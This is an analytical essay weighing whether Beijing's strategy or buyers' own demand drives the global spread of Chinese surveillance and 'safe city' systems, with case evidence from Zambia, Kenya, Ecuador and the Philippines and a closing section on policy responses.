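The argument that Chinese exports pose a distinct risk rests partly on export rules. China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires licences for goods that could endanger national security, help to make weapons of mass destruction or be used for terrorism, but it does not require an assessment of whether the buyer is likely to use them for repression. The United States and the European Union have adopted some controls that address repression, and their companies also have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity. Weber concludes that Chinese companies will serve governments that Western competitors might turn away. The University of Oxford's *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* argues that Beijing's policy of selling with "no strings attached" favours whoever controls the state, although it appears neutral.

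Vendors' staff may also take part in the abuse. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, and had helped the Zambian authorities get into opposition media's social media accounts. Huawei denied the allegations. Its general position is that it supplies technology and does not control how customers use it. This is reasonable for a camera it sold years ago, but less convincing when the contract includes training and continuing technical support, and it would not hold if the reports from Uganda and Zambia are right. The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of the work, or that anything peculiar to Huawei's technology had made it possible. Both cases also involved hacking phones and accounts rather than running a safe city.

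Ecuador's national camera and emergency system, ECU-911, is a more direct example. In 2011, President Rafael Correa bypassed public bidding to obtain it from China in exchange for oil, with Chinese state finance. Huawei and a Chinese state company, CEIEC, equipped its centres, and ECU-911 also acquired Russian voice and face recognition software. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, accused him of using the system in "perverse" ways to spy on political opponents, yet ECU-911 reportedly kept sharing footage with the intelligence service while Moreno's government investigated. Chinese finance helped Correa avoid initial scrutiny, but Ecuadorians were responsible for the misuse, which apparently continued after he left office.

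Studies that look beyond single cases give the claim little support. A 2020 IDS evidence review found little direct evidence that Chinese systems have more authoritarian potential than others. The institute's 2026 study is much more critical of how governments use the systems, but it does not overturn that finding, because it did not compare China's customers with similar countries that bought from other suppliers. The CSIS figures on the political freedom of Huawei's customers also lack this comparison.

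In the most direct challenge, a 2020 paper, Gagliardone found that Chinese finance had not made the African countries that received it more authoritarian, though he warned that weak regulation leaves room for abuse. His finding counts against any large effect but can't exclude a smaller one, since a police force could track a few dozen activists without changing its country's score on a measure of democracy.

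Companies from other countries also sell to governments with poor records. American, British, European and Israeli companies sell surveillance technology to African states, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*. In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Jili (2026) accepts that the systems can normalise intrusive monitoring and create dependence on the supplier, but objects to treating Chinese technology as an exceptional threat when it is part of a worldwide trade in intrusive tools.

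Chinese suppliers probably make some abuse easier by offering cheap credit and confidential contracts to governments that would otherwise have had to delay the purchase or justify it publicly. Nobody has shown that governments abuse their citizens more with a Chinese system than they would have with another vendor's.

### What Beijing intends

Weber's report found no unified Chinese strategy to export repression by technology. This finding carries extra weight because the report came out of an IRI programme set up to counter the Chinese Communist Party's influence, and its editor, Matt Schrader, had warned Western cities about Huawei in 2018. In the three case studies, Ecuador, Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia, Beijing had not pushed any government to misuse the technology, and the governments "simply made use of the technology and training on offer".

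In a dataset of Chinese state finance overseas, Weber's team found grants, cheap loans and export credits for surveillance projects, but no sign that Beijing favoured these projects over other exports. Cave and her co-authors rightly drew attention to China Eximbank's role in safe cities, but that role may therefore be consistent with the bank promoting Chinese industry in general.

Beijing has political aims in this field. In 2015 China, Russia and four Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct for information security at the United Nations that prioritized political stability and non-interference. Chinese companies also work hard to shape international technical standards, though Weber's team did not find that they dominated the main standards bodies. Weber says one of Beijing's goals is to make its own heavy use of surveillance seem normal elsewhere. Jili, writing about Africa, sees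 little evidence that China promotes a single model of government there. The two views are compatible if Beijing mainly wants nobody to object to such systems and cares less about which governments copy its own.

A government can want that without wanting the police in Kampala to follow a particular opposition leader. On present evidence, Beijing is indifferent to abuse by its customers, which is a serious charge but a different one from saying that it intends the abuse.

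Intent is more plausible where Beijing has its own targets abroad. Press reports describe Chinese surveillance technology being used to track Tibetans in Nepal, and Turquoise Roof warns that police who learn hacking in the new laboratory in Lhasa may use those skills against Tibetan exiles. The Chinese state would gain directly from such surveillance, whereas it gains little from watching Zambian journalists.

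## Local demand as a counterargument

Governments have their own reasons for wanting a safe city system. Voters and investors worry about crime, Chinese equipment is cheap and often comes with a loan, and a leader may want to keep watch on the opposition. If those reasons explain the trade, the cause lies in the buying countries, and an account centred on Beijing and its companies is mistaken.

According to Greitens, the first decision to adopt a system usually falls to a mayor, a provincial governor or a local head of public safety. These officials often have no role in foreign policy. They are responsible for crime, tourism, investment and jobs, and sometimes face an approaching election. They may choose a closed, ready-made Chinese system simply because it starts working sooner than the open systems the United States prefers. Local demand also extends to non-Chinese products. IBM reportedly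 has smart city projects in the Philippine cities of Makati, Cebu and Davao.

Some of the people closest to ASPI's project accept much of this argument. Peterson and Hoffman (2022) observe that democracies adopt these tools to reduce police workloads and solve more crimes; Hoffman also wrote the April 2019 report with Cave. Open Forum's *Engineering consent*, which draws on ASPI's map, describes governments "under liberal and illiberal regimes alike" as choosing to buy. The disagreement is about how far the seller shapes that choice, so the counterargument mainly challenges the claim that the party-state "drives" its companies' expansion.

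### What Greitens found

Greitens's research team searched corporate, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese for countries that adopted Chinese surveillance technology between 2008 and 2019. At least 80 countries had systems that met her definition of a full policing platform, and most of them adopted one in the last few years of that period. A search in four languages probably missed some projects in Russian-, Arabic- and Portuguese-speaking countries, and Greitens warns that the 2019 data are incomplete because of reporting delays.

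The late surge fits either explanation, because Chinese officials began promoting a "Digital Silk Road" of overseas technology projects in 2015, and facial recognition became cheaper and more accurate around the same time.

Greitens therefore looked at which countries bought Chinese platforms. She separates "push" factors, which come from China's strategy and its companies, from "pull" factors in the buying country. She found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt a platform, as were countries of strategic importance to China. The level of democracy made relatively little difference, and platforms appeared in France, Germany, Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia. This partly supplies the comparison missing from the CSIS finding that 71% of Huawei's agreements were with countries rated less than free.

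Her results only partly support the counterargument, since she concludes that push and pull both matter. The two are hard to compare because the 2020 report gives no figures for the size of either effect and refers readers to a book manuscript then in progress. The link with crime is also ambiguous, because a high crime rate gives a government both a reason and a respectable excuse to buy cameras.

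### Whether buyers get what they want

Governments may buy these systems to reduce crime, but Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on the platforms' effects outside China was "thin to nonexistent".

Kenya is the best-documented case. CSIS compared Huawei's claim of a 46% fall in crime in 2015 with police figures for Nairobi and Mombasa, the two cities that received the equipment in 2014. The figures did not match the claim in either city, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. Police figures are an imperfect test, because a force with a better emergency line may record more crimes, and nobody knows what would have happened without the cameras. They are still relevant because Huawei chose the crime rate as its measure of success and the figures come from its customer.

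Huawei made other claims that nobody can check. One presentation described an "XX Safe City" where violent crime fell by 15%, emergency response time dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and "citizen satisfaction" rose from 60.2% to 98.3%. It gave no place, period or source. The 15% drop matches the target in Huawei's Philippine agreement, which may be a coincidence.

Huawei's troubled projects in Pakistan are harder to interpret because the summary of ASPI's 2021 update in The Strategist does not specify which of them had political, technical or financial problems. These problems did not deter other customers. Saudi Arabia signed an agreement with Huawei in 2020, and projects in Duisburg, Germany, and Valenciennes, France, appeared to be continuing.

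Disappointing results do not necessarily reduce demand. Jili, who studies Nairobi's system, argues that officials rarely blame the technology when it fails to cut crime, and finds that they take the failure as a reason to commit to more of it. Officials may also want something other than safer streets, such as foreign investment, a project to show voters or a way to track opponents. Greitens points out that the same system can both improve public safety and help a government repress its critics. Weak evidence that these systems cut crime therefore undermines the most flattering version of the demand argument, in which buyers are solving a public problem, but local leaders may still be getting what they wanted.

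### Zambia under two presidents

Zambia shows how much a buying government can decide. *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026) follows two projects through a change of government, using interviews with Zambian officials and with Chinese and Zambian professionals. The larger project, Smart Zambia, mainly provided data centres, broadband and online government services, but also included surveillance. The other switched the country's television from analogue to digital.

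President Edgar Lungu's government signed a China Eximbank loan for Smart Zambia in March 2015, with Huawei as main contractor. The first phase cost over US$65 million and the second US$333.2 million. Some officials knew that Huawei's prices were inflated. They cited an email system for 12,000 users that cost nearly US$2.5 million, or roughly US$200 a user. They raised no formal objection because the president wanted the project. The procurement authority approved the contract only after the government had signed it. Several of Li's interviewees attributed Lungu's enthusiasm to the coming 2016 election and to alleged commissions for senior ministers. If they were right, local politicians wanted the project for reasons that had little to do with crime.

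Even with President Lungu's support, the full surveillance rollout had stalled by 2019–2020 and never got beyond limited pilot zones. Officials objected to the cost, the debt and the weak procurement checks, but not to the technology in principle. Zambia defaulted on its debt in 2020. After Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in August 2021, his government reviewed the country's borrowing, and in 2022 it cancelled the part of Smart Zambia's second phase for which the bank had not yet released the money. Officials had come to see Lungu's plans for more surveillance in Lusaka as politically risky and financially questionable.

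Zambian officials also asserted themselves over the television project. In 2019 two ministries worked together to deport the Chinese chief executive of the joint venture that ran it. The official reason was abusive language, but Li's interviewees said the ministries thought he was too assertive. In October 2023 a delegation went to Beijing to ask for debt relief and better terms.

The lending record also supports the demand argument. Researchers at Boston University recorded US$961.9 million in Chinese loans for information and communications technology in Zambia between 2000 and 2024, about 77% of it under Lungu. The lender and the main companies stayed the same throughout while the president changed. But Hichilema also inherited a default, which would have discouraged new borrowing under any president.

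His government's freedom was limited because cancelling Chinese projects risked offending a creditor whose cooperation Zambia needed to restructure its debt. By one estimate, the government had also removed over 300 civil servants, and many of their replacements knew little about the projects they now had to oversee. The cancellation did not end Chinese surveillance in the capital, Lusaka, which Nyabiage still listed in April 2026 among the cities that use it.

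### Subsidised credit

Cave and colleagues offered one reply to the demand argument by drawing attention to China Eximbank's loans. A government's decision to buy a system is weaker evidence of local demand when a foreign state bank lends nearly the whole price, as in the Philippines.

According to CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, state support often allows Huawei and ZTE to offer prices 30–40% below those of American and European firms. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a paper from the research group AidData, describes Huawei as pitching its surveillance products to national security agencies with subsidised Eximbank finance. In such a case, the seller may have approached the buyer before the buyer asked for anything. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues that buyers have their own ambitions but that Beijing's promotion of the technology shapes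 what they adopt.

Cheap credit explains how a government could afford the cameras and why it bought them from a Chinese company, but not why it wanted cameras rather than a road. Weber's finding that Beijing did not favour surveillance over other exports suggests that the loans mostly help governments afford what they already want. The loans still matter, because many of these purchases would not happen in poor countries without them.

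### Consent and dependence

The remaining replies come from other researchers, including one of Cave's co-authors. "Local demand" nearly always means demand from leaders, and the people being watched may disagree with them. Zambia's government barely consulted the public on Smart Zambia. In the Philippines, legislators objected to the Huawei deal on privacy and cybersecurity grounds and cited China's National Intelligence Law. The interior secretary, Eduardo Año, answered that Filipinos would handle all the data and manage the project. Citizens in Malta objected to facial recognition in a similar partnership, and the partnership's director promised that data would stay in the country and that Huawei would have no direct access, even for technical support.

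Hoffman (2021) writes in *Double-Edged Sword* that the Chinese Communist Party does not clearly separate public goods such as traffic safety from the suppression of dissent, and that it uses smart city technology for both. A mayor who buys a platform that can identify faces to help with car theft may also acquire the means to follow protesters, whether or not the platform was made in China.

The objection about consent is morally important, but it does not refute the demand argument as a causal explanation. If a president buys a system that his citizens would have rejected, the cause is still local. The objection shifts blame towards the buying government, where supporters of the demand argument already wanted to direct attention.

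Dependence on the vendor is a better answer to the local demand argument because it concerns what happens after the purchase. Hillman and McCalpin warned that high replacement costs may lock a country into Huawei's equipment. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, the systems also tie governments to Chinese software and servicing, and constant monitoring becomes normal once they are running. The Strategist's *China's AI deployment in Africa poses risks to security and sovereignty* notes that Huawei often proposes continuing technical support. A government may therefore keep a system for years after it stops wanting it. In Zambia, Hichilema could cancel undrawn loans but not the debt for what Huawei had already built.

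Every supplier of complex software creates some of this dependence. *In whose tech we trust* (Bassi, Gilding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dependence is greater with Huawei, which keeps most of its research, development and manufacturing inside China. Outsiders find it harder to verify what the company does, and customers rely on it more for maintenance and upgrades.

Jili takes the argument about dependence furthest. He accepts that African leaders want these systems and criticises accounts that treat African governments as passive recipients. But he argues that surveillance may weaken the state, though leaders want it in order to strengthen the state. A government that hands part of its policing to a company such as Huawei becomes in part a "holding company" that franchises out its own functions. The system also makes citizens distrust the government, which weakens its authority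 further.

This paradox explains how a government can buy a system voluntarily and still end up weaker. It remains a hypothesis, which Jili is investigating in Nairobi, and it may overstate how much control a government gives up. A police force that relies on Huawei's engineers still decides whom to arrest, but it loses the ability to run, repair or replace its own equipment without the company's help. It would lose much of that ability with an American vendor too.

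### What follows for policy

Someone who thinks Beijing drives the trade will want to restrict the suppliers. Cave was sympathetic to restrictions in the case of 5G, where she rejected Greg Austin's broader argument against those who wanted to ban Huawei. Her joint report of November 2019 recommended greater transparency about the companies' work, a milder measure than restriction.

In a November 2025 ASPI study that Cave did not co-write, Bassi and colleagues compared how Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea restrict suppliers. All except South Korea kept Chinese vendors out of their 5G networks or, in Singapore's case, its national core networks, but only Australia announced an outright ban. India required equipment from "trusted sources" and left Chinese companies off the list, Japan tightened its procurement rules, and Singapore set technical standards that led operators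 to choose other suppliers. These quiet methods reduced the risk of retaliation from Beijing.

India now applies its approach to surveillance cameras as well. Since April 2025 manufacturers have had to submit internet-connected models to government laboratories before selling them, and no Chinese model has obtained a certificate. The policy also protects Indian manufacturers, so security is not its only purpose.

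The researchers chose the five countries because their policies were among the clearest and most mature in the region. Many Pacific island governments have small budgets and put price first. A Chinese offer that includes finance and quick delivery is hard for them to refuse, and an Australian ban does not change that.

If demand is the main cause, the remedy is to offer buyers something better. Greitens suggests that the United States "may want to talk less about China itself" and more about its own alternatives, and that it should address mayors and police chiefs as well as foreign ministries. Warnings about Chinese cameras may also conflict with other American aims. In Latin America, Washington wanted less crime so that fewer people would migrate north, and local officials were buying the cameras to reduce crime. However, a competing offer would have to close a price gap of 30–40%, and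 the same police could use a Western system for the same abuses.

Stronger laws in the buying countries would help whichever explanation is right. Greitens recommends using foreign aid to help weak democracies write legal safeguards, and wants the United States to play a larger role in setting international standards. In late 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance technology to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, since 2016, and that half had won approval.

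Contracts can serve some of the same purposes. The Strategist's *Building trust into tech*, which presents the ASPI study's findings, recommends including exit rights in contracts and judging every vendor, foreign or domestic, on ownership, operational control, access and legal authority. An exit right would reduce the dependence that Hillman and McCalpin describe, if the buyer can afford a replacement. Li recommends that Zambia keep the specialists who monitor contracts in their posts when the government changes.

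Law is hard to rely on because the government that writes it is often also the customer, as Serbia's draft police laws showed. In Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, Peterson and Hoffman partly address this by recommending that civil society groups discuss the advantages and disadvantages of AI policing with local communities, support research into abuses, and take part in setting technical standards.
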